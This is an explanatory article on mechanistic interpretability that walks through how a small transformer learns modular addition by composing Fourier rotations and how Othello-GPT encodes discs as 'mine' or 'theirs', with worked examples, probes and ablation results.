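# Fourier Arithmetic and Relative Board Encodings: Unanticipated Mechanisms in Small Transformers

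## Small transformers, probes and the two tasks

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its answers by examining the numbers inside it. Two early studies of small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, found concepts the researchers had not set out to look for. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network converts each number into sines and cosines and adds by composing rotations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. This network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas *Emergent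 World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) had searched it for an encoding of each disc as black or white.

### Inside a small transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and produces a score for every possible answer. The addition network receives three tokens: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. For Othello-GPT, each token is a square where a player has placed a disc, so a game in progress is a list such as C5, C4, E3. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens because four of the board's 64 squares are full before play begins.

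The first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector, a list of 128 numbers in the addition network and 512 in Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues started the Othello embedding from random values, so it initially contained no information that C4 lies directly below B4. The addition network likewise starts with no information that 6 comes after 5. Any order or geometry in the final vectors comes from training.

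Each token position carries a running vector, called the residual stream, from the embedding onwards. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and adds its results back, while the stream itself does no processing. A layer has two parts.

- Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, reads from all of them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the residual stream.
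- The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces every negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. The individual values that come out of the ReLU are the MLP's neurons.

If *x* is the residual stream at some position when it enters a layer, the layer does this:

*x*′ = *x* + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

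*x*″ = *x*′ + *W*<sub>out</sub> ReLU(*W*<sub>in</sub> *x*′)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the raw scores for the possible answers, and softmax converts these into probabilities. The addition network has a single layer with four heads and 512 neurons, and its answer comes from the logits at the equals sign. Only attention moves information between tokens, so it has to bring *a* and *b* to that position. Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight heads each.

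### Features as directions

A network's activations are the internal numbers it produces on a given input. Reading them one at a time rarely helps in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so the 37th entry of the vector has no special significance. In the MLP, by contrast, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron can have its own meaning. Often, though, one neuron responds to several concepts that seem unrelated.

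Researchers therefore look for features, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as geometric structures in activation space that predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the network expresses it. The simplest such structure is a direction, a fixed vector *d*. The dot product of *d* with the residual stream measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of *d* to the stream strengthens it. The standard example comes from older language models, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so a single direction represents gender.

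The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features in general this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that the feature isn't one of those represented as directions. Even the analogy pattern depends on the test. Lee and colleagues cite a set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. They want researchers who claim linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and data. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

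A point on a circle is not a single direction, but its cosine and sine can each have one. Whether the addition network counts as "linear" therefore depends on whether a researcher treats the point or its cosine and sine as the features. The same question arises for disc colour in the Othello network.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on another network's activations. To build one for Othello-GPT, the researcher runs the network on many games, saves the residual stream at some layer, and labels each saved vector with a fact about the game, such as whether square E6 is black, white or empty. The probe learns to predict the label from the vector, and the researcher tests it on games left out of its training.

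A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations *x*. For one square it computes softmax(*Wx*), where *W* has three rows of 512 weights, one row per answer, and each row is a candidate direction for that answer. It can detect whether E6 is empty if some direction encodes that fact. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)). It can also detect whether exactly one of two facts is true, which no weighted sum of the two can determine.

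A nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, in which case its accuracy reveals little about how the network stores anything. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. If a probe does about as well on that copy, its accuracy can be explained by the probe's own computation or by traces of the input that survive any processing. Linear probes are less prone to this problem, and they also provide a vector that researchers can use in experiments.

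Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses what it reads, because the residual stream can contain information that no later layer uses.

### Interventions, ablation and patching

To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change its activations and observe the output. In an intervention, they choose the change based on an interpretation of the activations and use that interpretation to predict the result. In the Othello study, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for one square to the residual stream and checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal with that disc flipped. The update is *x* ← *x* + α*d*, where *x* is the residual stream activation, *d* is the direction and α sets the strength of the change.

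Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value. In the addition study, Nanda and colleagues ablated the connection that carries the residual stream around the MLP. The network's accuracy did not change, so they could concentrate on the MLP's neurons.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then pastes one of them into a run on the Colosseum sentence and checks whether the answer shifts towards "Paris". Both sentences are in English and state where a landmark is, so a shift points to the part of the network that handles the choice of landmark.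 Zeroing the same activation could also disrupt the model's handling of English or of locations in general.

The direction of the patch also matters. Patching an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from the failing run into the working one tests whether the original activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show how the results can differ. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but corrupting A alone ruins it. If either component is enough, corrupting A alone leaves the output intact, and a careless reader would conclude that A plays no role.

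### Modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, divides the sum by a number *p*, and keeps the remainder. Hours on a clock work this way with *p* = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The addition network uses *p* = 113, which corresponds to a clock face with 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112. A hand that starts at 70 and moves forward 60 marks passes the top and stops at 17, since 130 − 113 = 17.

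There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest, so a network that only memorized the training answers would fail the test. For a long stretch of training the network behaved as if it had only memorized them, and then its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. The study set out to explain this delayed success, known as grokking.

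The network receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols. Rotation looks like the obvious method to people because they already know the order of the numbers and can picture them on a clock face.

### Othello

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Play starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

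With letters for rows and numbers for columns, Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. After the opening moves C5, C4 and E3, White plays F4. Above it in column 4 are black discs on E4 and D4, then a white disc on C4. Both black discs turn white, including the one on D4, which the new disc does not touch. On a fuller board, a move can flip discs almost from edge to edge.

The table tracks two discs through these four moves. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player who moves next and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent.

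| Position | Next to move | Disc on D4 | Disc on D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | black, mine | white, theirs |
| After Black C5 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| After White C4 | Black | white, theirs | black, mine |
| After Black E3 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| After White F4 | Black | white, theirs | black, mine |

From the first move on, the disc on D5 stays black, but its label alternates between "theirs" and "mine" every turn. The disc on D4 changes colour on three consecutive moves and remains "theirs" throughout.

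Othello-GPT receives only the list of squares played. The tokens don't include the disc colours or the player, but a move's position in the list nearly always indicates who made it, because passes are rare. The occupied squares are easy to recover from this list because a filled square stays filled. The colours are harder to recover because they depend on combinations of moves. For example, White's F4 changes D4 only because White put a disc on C4 two moves earlier, and a later move may change it back.

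### Known tasks, unknown variables

A programmer could easily write several correct programs for either task, each keeping track of different things. For modular addition, one program looks up the answer in a table of 12,769 entries. Another adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. A third turns a hand around a circle with 113 positions. All three give the same answers, so checking the answers can't tell them apart. Similarly, an Othello program might store a board of black and white discs and whose turn it is, or a board of "mine" and "theirs" that it relabels after every move. Both versions would list the same legal moves.

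A researcher can know exactly what a network computes without knowing which variables it uses. Probes alone don't solve this problem, because training one requires labels for a variable that someone has already identified. When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or the network may encode it using a different variable that nobody labeled. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions" in the Othello study, where black and white seem the sensible categories to a person looking at the board. The addition network presents the same difficulty, since someone would have had to suspect that it used the cosine of 2π × 14*a*/113 before training a probe for that wave.

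Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research stays with concepts people readily understand. They allow that a network could also rely on a concept that has no natural description in human terms. That would be a harder problem than these two cases, because the researchers already had the concepts of sine, cosine and "mine".

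## How periodic structure was noticed in networks trained on modular addition, 2021–2022

The first published hint that networks arrange numbers in circles came from plots in a study of how networks generalise. The study's main finding was grokking.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One table gave *x* + *y* mod 97 for every pair of numbers, another gave *x*/*y* mod 97, and a third gave the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in turn. The researchers hid part of each table, trained a network on the rest, and checked whether it could supply the missing entries.

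"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" opens with the example of a network trained on half of the division table mod 97. The network got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For the rearrangement table, with about 25 to 30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared. For a few tables, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* mod 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the entries.

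Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which continually shrinks every weight towards zero during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. They could produce grokking without it, though, and switched it off for the division example. Nanda and colleagues later saw no grokking in their addition network without regularisation (training rules, such as weight decay, that favour simpler solutions). The experiments differ in task, network depth and the number of examples per training step, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

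In the addition network, accuracy on unseen questions rose after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Before that, the network's loss on those questions was worse than random guessing would give. Nanda explained why in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. A network matches random guessing by giving every answer equal probability when it has no information. Training never rewards that here, because the network already gets every training question right.

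Grokking doesn't require a transformer or arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no hidden layers. The cause of grokking was still under study in September 2026, when *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* linked it to weight decay. Explaining the delay is a separate problem from working out what procedure the network learns, and the circles are relevant to the second.

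### Circles in the learned weights

These networks also received the numbers as unordered symbols. Power and colleagues pointed out that addition mod 96 and multiplication mod 97 (leaving out zero) are therefore the same task for a network, because their tables differ only in the names of the symbols.

To look for order, they took the matrix of the output layer, which has one vector for each possible answer, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE. This method tries to keep nearby vectors close together, though it can distort distances and overall shape. For modular addition, the answers formed a circle, which could be traced by drawing a line from each number to the number 8 larger.

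With hindsight, a single wave can account for that. Suppose the network places each number *n* at the angle 2π × 12*n*/97. Adding 8 to *n* then moves it 96/97 of a full turn, so *n* + 8 sits one place behind *n*. The arrangement would look scrambled to anyone expecting 0, 1, 2, 3 in sequence.

Power and colleagues thought the plots reflected the mathematical object behind the table. They reported circles and cylinders for modular arithmetic and, for permutations, clusters that matched known subdivisions of the group. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. They suggested that such plots might one day help people gain intuitions about unfamiliar mathematical objects, but did not work out how the network used the circle to add.

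In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) plotted the input embeddings of a transformer learning modular addition along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. During training, the embeddings changed from a disordered cloud to an ordered figure at about the time the network began to generalise. The researchers concluded that generalisation comes from a well-structured representation.

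They developed this idea in a simpler network that adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. For ordinary addition the argument is short. Write *E*<sub>5</sub> for the embedding of 5, and suppose that

*E*<sub>5</sub> + *E*<sub>9</sub> = *E*<sub>6</sub> + *E*<sub>8</sub>.

When the embeddings of 5, 6, 8 and 9 form a parallelogram, the decoder receives exactly the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8. If it has learned from a training example that 6 + 8 is 14, it must also answer 14 for 5 + 9. With enough parallelograms, the embeddings of all the numbers must lie at equal intervals along a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that training would reliably produce this line only with more than about 40% of the examples, and experimental results matched this prediction.

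Modular addition fits the argument less neatly. With numbers mod 11, Liu and colleagues found the embeddings on a circle and the decoder's answers arranged around its centre like slices of a pizza. The answer for two inputs is the slice that contains their midpoint. On the circle, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the same direction from the centre as the point for 2, but closer in. The sums *E*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>3</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub> are therefore different vectors, even though the decoder should map both to 4. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their theory would need a broader definition of a parallelogram to cover this case. They had tied the circle to generalisation, but they still treated the decoder as a general-purpose network that learned whatever mapping it needed.

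### Periodic activations

Neel Nanda started on the problem in 2022, while on holiday after leaving the AI company Anthropic. He told Filan on AXRP that he had no idea what was happening in grokking, but that the network was small enough that he should be able to reverse engineer it. Nanda and Lieberum published the first write-up, a blog post titled *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on 15 August 2022.

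That post credits Tom Lieberum with first observing the periodicity. He reproduced grokking on modular subtraction, found that a single layer without LayerNorm (the rescaling step that transformers normally include) was enough, and noticed that the activations and weights were strongly periodic. Nanda did the rest of the analysis.

A researcher can see the periodicity by plotting one number inside the network, such as the activation of a single neuron, for all 12,769 pairs of inputs. The plot is a grid with *a* along one side, *b* along the other, and a colour for each value. For the first neuron in the addition network, the pattern repeats 42 times across the grid. For the first head's attention from the equals sign to *a*, it repeats 35 times.

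Making this plot doesn't require guessing a variable or labeling data, so it avoids the main weakness of probes. But it does depend on the researcher's choice to arrange the rows and columns in numerical order, from 0 to 112. The network never received this ordering, and shuffling the rows and columns would make the same activations look like noise.

Nanda and Lieberum said the periodic activations were the key motivation for using the Fourier transform, a standard tool for functions that repeat. On AXRP, Nanda said he spent a week and a half staring at the weights before he understood the algorithm, and another week or two refining the account. He did not describe what he tried first or how he got from the periodic patterns to the full algorithm.

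It is also unclear whether the published circles helped him. In his undated talk slides, *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics*, the circle plots come just before a slide headed "Insight: Apply the Fourier Transform", but he may have chosen that order only because it was convenient for teaching. In the blog post, the circles appear near the end, among the things the algorithm explains.

### The discrete Fourier transform

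Any function on the numbers 0 to 112 is a list of 113 values, so it can be treated as a vector with 113 entries. Normally each entry gives the function's value at one number. The discrete Fourier transform describes the same vector using a different set of coordinates, one for each of 113 fixed waves:

*f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ [*a*<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*kx*/113) + *b*<sub>*k*</sub> sin(2π*kx*/113)], for *k* from 1 to 56.

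The frequency *k* is the number of full cycles the wave completes as *x* goes once around the 113 numbers. There are 56 cosines, 56 sines and one constant, for 113 in total. Frequencies above 56 add nothing new, because at whole numbers a cosine of frequency 112 has the same values as a cosine of frequency 1.

To find out how much of a wave a function contains, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

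*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = (2/113) Σ *f*(*x*) cos(2π*kx*/113), for *x* from 0 to 112.

The formula for *b*<sub>*k*</sub> uses the sine instead. The waves are at right angles to one another, so after rescaling each to length 1, switching from the ordinary coordinates to the wave coordinates is just a rotation (possibly with a reflection). It is a change of basis that neither adds nor loses information. What changes is how many of the coordinates are close to zero:

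| Function | Values at the 113 numbers | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the number 20, 0 elsewhere | One nonzero value | Equal strength at all 56 frequencies |
| cos(2π × 14*x*/113) | All nonzero | One nonzero coefficient |
| Random values | Spread over all 113 | Spread over all 113 |

The embedding matrix gives each number from 0 to 112 a vector with 128 entries, so each entry position defines a function on those numbers. Nanda and Lieberum took the Fourier transform of all 128 functions, then calculated the combined size of the 128 coefficients for each wave.

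If the matrix were random, the plot would be almost flat. Rotating a set of independent, normally distributed values gives another set of the same kind, so no wave would stand out. With 128 coefficients per wave, the sizes would typically vary by only about 6% around their average. In the trained network, only six frequencies (14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52) had sizes clearly above zero, and the other 50 had almost disappeared. Weight decay makes this easier to interpret because it shrinks weights that don't help reduce the training loss.

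A sparse plot is good evidence only if the researcher didn't choose the coordinates to make it sparse. Principal components, for example, are fitted to the matrix, so they will concentrate it into a few directions whenever it has any structure. The Fourier basis, by contrast, depends only on the number 113, and there would be no reason to expect a network that stored the numbers in some other way to leave 50 of the 56 frequencies empty.

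The transform also covers all 56 frequencies in one calculation, so nobody had to suspect frequency 14 before finding it.

The heatmaps need a two-dimensional Fourier transform, because each depends on both *a* and *b*. Its basis consists of every wave in *a* multiplied by every wave in *b*, including the constants, so it has as many terms as there are input pairs. About nine of these terms are enough to describe most neurons: the constant, the sine and cosine of *a* at one frequency, the same two for *b*, and the four products between them. Those products also appear in the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and the algorithm Nanda inferred uses them to add the numbers by composing rotations.

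The circle plots now had an explanation. If a network stores the cosine and sine of the same wave along two directions, plotting one against the other gives a circle. In Nanda's network, however, the first two principal components belonged to waves of different frequencies, so plotting them did not give a circle. Someone using the earlier method could have found no clear pattern in this network, even though its embedding consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines.

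### How unexpected the algorithm was

In mathematics, the numbers 0 to 112 under addition mod 113 form a cyclic group, and Fourier analysis is the standard way to study functions on such a group. The reason is that its waves turn addition into multiplication. In the notation of complex numbers, each frequency has a function χ(*x*) = *e*<sup>2π*ikx*/113</sup>, called a character, with the property

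χ(*a* + *b*) = χ(*a*) χ(*b*).

Multiplying two complex numbers adds their angles. A mathematician asked to add mod 113 using smooth quantities might well suggest using this property. Nanda told Filan on AXRP that the algorithm has deep links to representation theory and character theory, which extend this idea to other groups.

Even so, someone could know that a method exists without predicting that training would find it. Neither of the teams that published plots of circles had worked out a procedure based on characters, and Nanda and Lieberum stated that the algorithm came purely from training, with nothing done to encourage it. Someone who had guessed the general method still could not have predicted the frequencies, which appear arbitrary and change with the random initial weights.

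When Filan remarked on AXRP that the algorithm makes a lot of sense once you see it, Nanda agreed but said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He added that a researcher at DeepMind had come up with it independently, which he took as a sign that people who engaged with the problem could reasonably converge on it. The discovery took weeks of confused work, but it probably did not depend on one person's lucky idea, since the mathematics was old, circles had already appeared in two papers, and the network was small enough to plot its response to every possible input.

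In a later self-review attached to the post by Nanda and Lieberum, Nanda wrote that he had "semi-accidentally" picked a problem that people already cared about and that was unusually easy to analyze. He was proud of the work mainly because it proved that researchers could recover a non-trivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network.

He thought people overrated both the algorithm and the explanation of grokking. He didn't expect the Fourier techniques to be much use on real models because they were so specific to modular addition, although he had some hope that they would help explain how language models add. He described grokking as a fragile state that appears only with the right training settings, since a little more or less data makes a network generalise or memorise immediately. He warned that even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret than the addition network.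 He considered further work on small algorithmic tasks "largely played out" and had moved his own research to language models.

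## The trigonometric algorithm for modular addition and how it was tested

The sparse Fourier plot shows which waves the addition network stores, but not how the network computes an answer from waves in *a* and *b*. Nanda and colleagues proposed a procedure, which they named the Fourier multiplication algorithm (called the Clock in later papers), and tested it in detail on one trained network.

This was the one-layer network introduced earlier, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It was trained for 40,000 epochs with weight decay set to 1, and each epoch was a single weight update using all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs.

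Most of the tests measure loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. The trained network's loss on unseen pairs is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the wrong answers together have a probability of about one in four million.

### The algorithm

The method represents each number *a* as a rotation through the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for a wave of frequency *k*. Rotating by *wa* and then by *wb* gives a total rotation of *w*(*a* + *b*). Adding 113 to the sum adds exactly *k* full turns, which doesn't change the final position, so the method needs no separate step for taking the remainder.

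The network works with the hand's coordinates, which are a cosine and a sine:

1. The embedding matrix supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for each key frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
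3. The output matrices score every possible answer *c* by turning the hand back through *wc*:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
4. The same matrices add the scores from all the key frequencies, each with its own weight. The total is the logit for *c*.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when the hand returns exactly to its starting point. The only *c* that returns it there is the remainder of *a* + *b*.

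### A worked example with seven numbers

The algorithm can be worked through by hand on a circle with seven marks. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, their sum is 8, so the right answer mod 7 is 1. At frequency 1, each mark is 2π/7, or about 51.4°, from the next.

The embedding gives −0.9010 and 0.4339 as the cosine and sine for 3, and −0.2225 and −0.9749 for 5. Step 2 then gives

cosine of the sum: (−0.9010)(−0.2225) − (0.4339)(−0.9749) = 0.623
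sine of the sum: (0.4339)(−0.2225) + (−0.9010)(−0.9749) = 0.782

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the position of the number 1. Step 3 compares that position with each possible answer, and the table shows the scores for all three frequencies mod 7.

| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
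| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, score 0.62. Over the three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same three scores in some order, and they add up to −0.5. The right answer scores 1 at each frequency, for a total of 3.

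### Why the network needs several frequencies

With 113 marks, the best wrong answers come much closer to the correct answer's score. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and the hand stops 1/113 of a turn short of its starting point. An answer wrong by 16 scores 0.994. No other single frequency does better, because 113 is prime and every frequency therefore places two wrong answers one mark from the starting point, where they score 0.998.

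The frequencies differ in which wrong answers they place there. At frequency 35, the answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.990, so adding the two waves eliminates it. The answer wrong by 16 still scores 0.96 at frequency 35, but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, but 52 × 16 leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 113, and the cosine of 41/113 of a turn is −0.65.) If the network's five key frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, those off by 16, would score about 2.6.

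With a wide gap, the network doesn't need large weights, which weight decay penalises. To put the right answer's logit 10 above every other, a single wave would need an amplitude of about 6,500, while five waves would need only about 4 each.

### Where the multiplication happens

Most of the algorithm is easy for a neural network. The embedding matrix is a lookup table with a separate entry for each number, so it can hold any function of *a*, including a cosine. Step 3 multiplies by cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*), which are constants for any given answer and can serve as weights in a matrix. Step 4 is addition. Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A matrix can't do that, so the network has to use its nonlinear parts, the attention heads and the ReLU.

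A head multiplies when it uses one quantity to decide how much of another to read. In this network, each head at the equals sign divides its attention almost entirely between *a* and *b*, and the equals sign itself gets 0.1% to 0.4%. If *A* is the weight on *a*, the weight on *b* is therefore about 1 − *A*. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's weights closely follow a formula with a single frequency:

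*A* = 0.5 + α[cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*)] + β[sin(*wa*) − sin(*wb*)]

The fit explains 98% to 99% of the variance, depending on the head. To see where the products come from, set β to zero and suppose that the head reads a cosine from each position. Its output is

*A* cos(*wa*) + (1 − *A*) cos(*wb*) = ½[cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)] + α[cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*)]²

Expanding the square gives the term −2α cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), which contains one of the products that step 2 needs.

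Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, is nonlinear, but this formula treats it as linear. When the researchers replaced softmax with its best linear fit, the loss on unseen pairs fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two have attention patterns at frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so when one puts extra weight on *a*, the other puts the same extra weight on *b*. Since they read nearly the same information from each position, the products cancel when their outputs are added, leaving a sum that strengthens all five key frequencies in the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads make up for it.

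The remaining frequencies, 14, 41 and 42, have no head that multiplies, so their products presumably come from the MLP. A ReLU neuron can produce a product even though it only adds its inputs before applying the ReLU. For example, if *x* and *y* are each 1 or −1, ReLU(*x* + *y*) is 2 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which equals ½(1 + *x* + *y* + *xy*). Waves also take the values in between, so for them this equation is only approximate, but the output still contains a product term.

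### Evidence from the weights and activations

The later parts of the network make significant use of five of the six frequencies in the embedding (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits. Only 20 of the 12,769 components were sizeable, and these were the four products in the step 2 identities for each key frequency. Waves in *a* alone or *b* alone were no longer sizeable.

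Periodicity is only suggestive evidence for the trigonometric algorithm, because other procedures could use the same waves. One is the Pizza algorithm, which later researchers found in similar networks. The output matrices provide a more specific test. The skip connection around the MLP has little effect on the logits, so they are approximately a fixed matrix times the 512 neuron activations. This matrix has 113 rows, so the logits could in principle depend on up to 113 independent directions in the activations.

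The trained matrix uses about ten input directions. For each key frequency, one direction feeds the cosine pattern cos(*wc*) across the answers and another feeds the sine pattern sin(*wc*). When the researchers rebuilt the matrix from these ten directions alone, it differed from the original by less than 0.55% of the original's size.

The algorithm also predicts what the neurons produce along each direction. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, for instance, the activations should add up to a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). This requires the two products in the identity to have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measured values were

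44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

A single cosine of the sum explained 93.2% of the variance along this direction, and the figure ranged from 93.2% to 98.2% across all ten directions. An undated set of reading notes, *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*, states the prediction more simply: pairs with the same sum, such as 8 + 0 and 4 + 4, should give the same value along each direction.

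Most individual neurons also fit this account. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had more than 85% of their variance explained by a formula made of single waves and products of two waves at one key frequency. Neurons also affect the logits mainly at their own frequency. The 44 neurons for frequency 14, for example, act almost entirely through the sine and cosine patterns at that frequency. The network therefore resembles five separate calculations, one for each key frequency, that run in parallel and have their results added together at the end.

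### Evidence from ablations

If the trigonometric formulas capture what the network computes, replacing parts of the network with them should do little harm. The table gives the results Nanda and colleagues reported.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
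| Keep only the ten output directions in the neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten output directions from the neurons | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last replacement is the most demanding. There are 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.44 million, one for every combination of two inputs and an answer. The researchers approximated all of them with

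α₁₄ cos(*w*₁₄(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + … + α₅₂ cos(*w*₅₂(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which has one adjustable coefficient for each key frequency. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and using it in place of the real logits reduced the loss by about four fifths.

The remaining 5% of the variance evidently hurts more than it helps. But the network was already right on nearly every pair, so the improvement is only in the confidence of its answers. Removing the ten output directions has a more serious effect. It raises the loss above the 4.7 that comes from guessing, which shows that the network depends on them.

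When Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits one at a time, the loss rose significantly for each of the five key frequencies and did not rise for any of the other 51.

They repeated the main checks on four networks with the same design but different random starting weights:

| Network | Key frequencies | Original loss | Without key frequencies | With only key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
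| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Nanda and colleagues also examined networks with two layers, with other primes and with different amounts of training data. They concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some variation of the algorithm, though the fit was not always as good. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the sum of cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, did not have sparse embeddings.

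### What stayed unexplained

The evidence is better for the output than for step 2. *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model* objects that finding a representation of *a* + *b* at the end of the network doesn't explain how the network computed it, because a network that answers correctly must represent the sum by then. It also questions whether the network uses the trigonometric identities.

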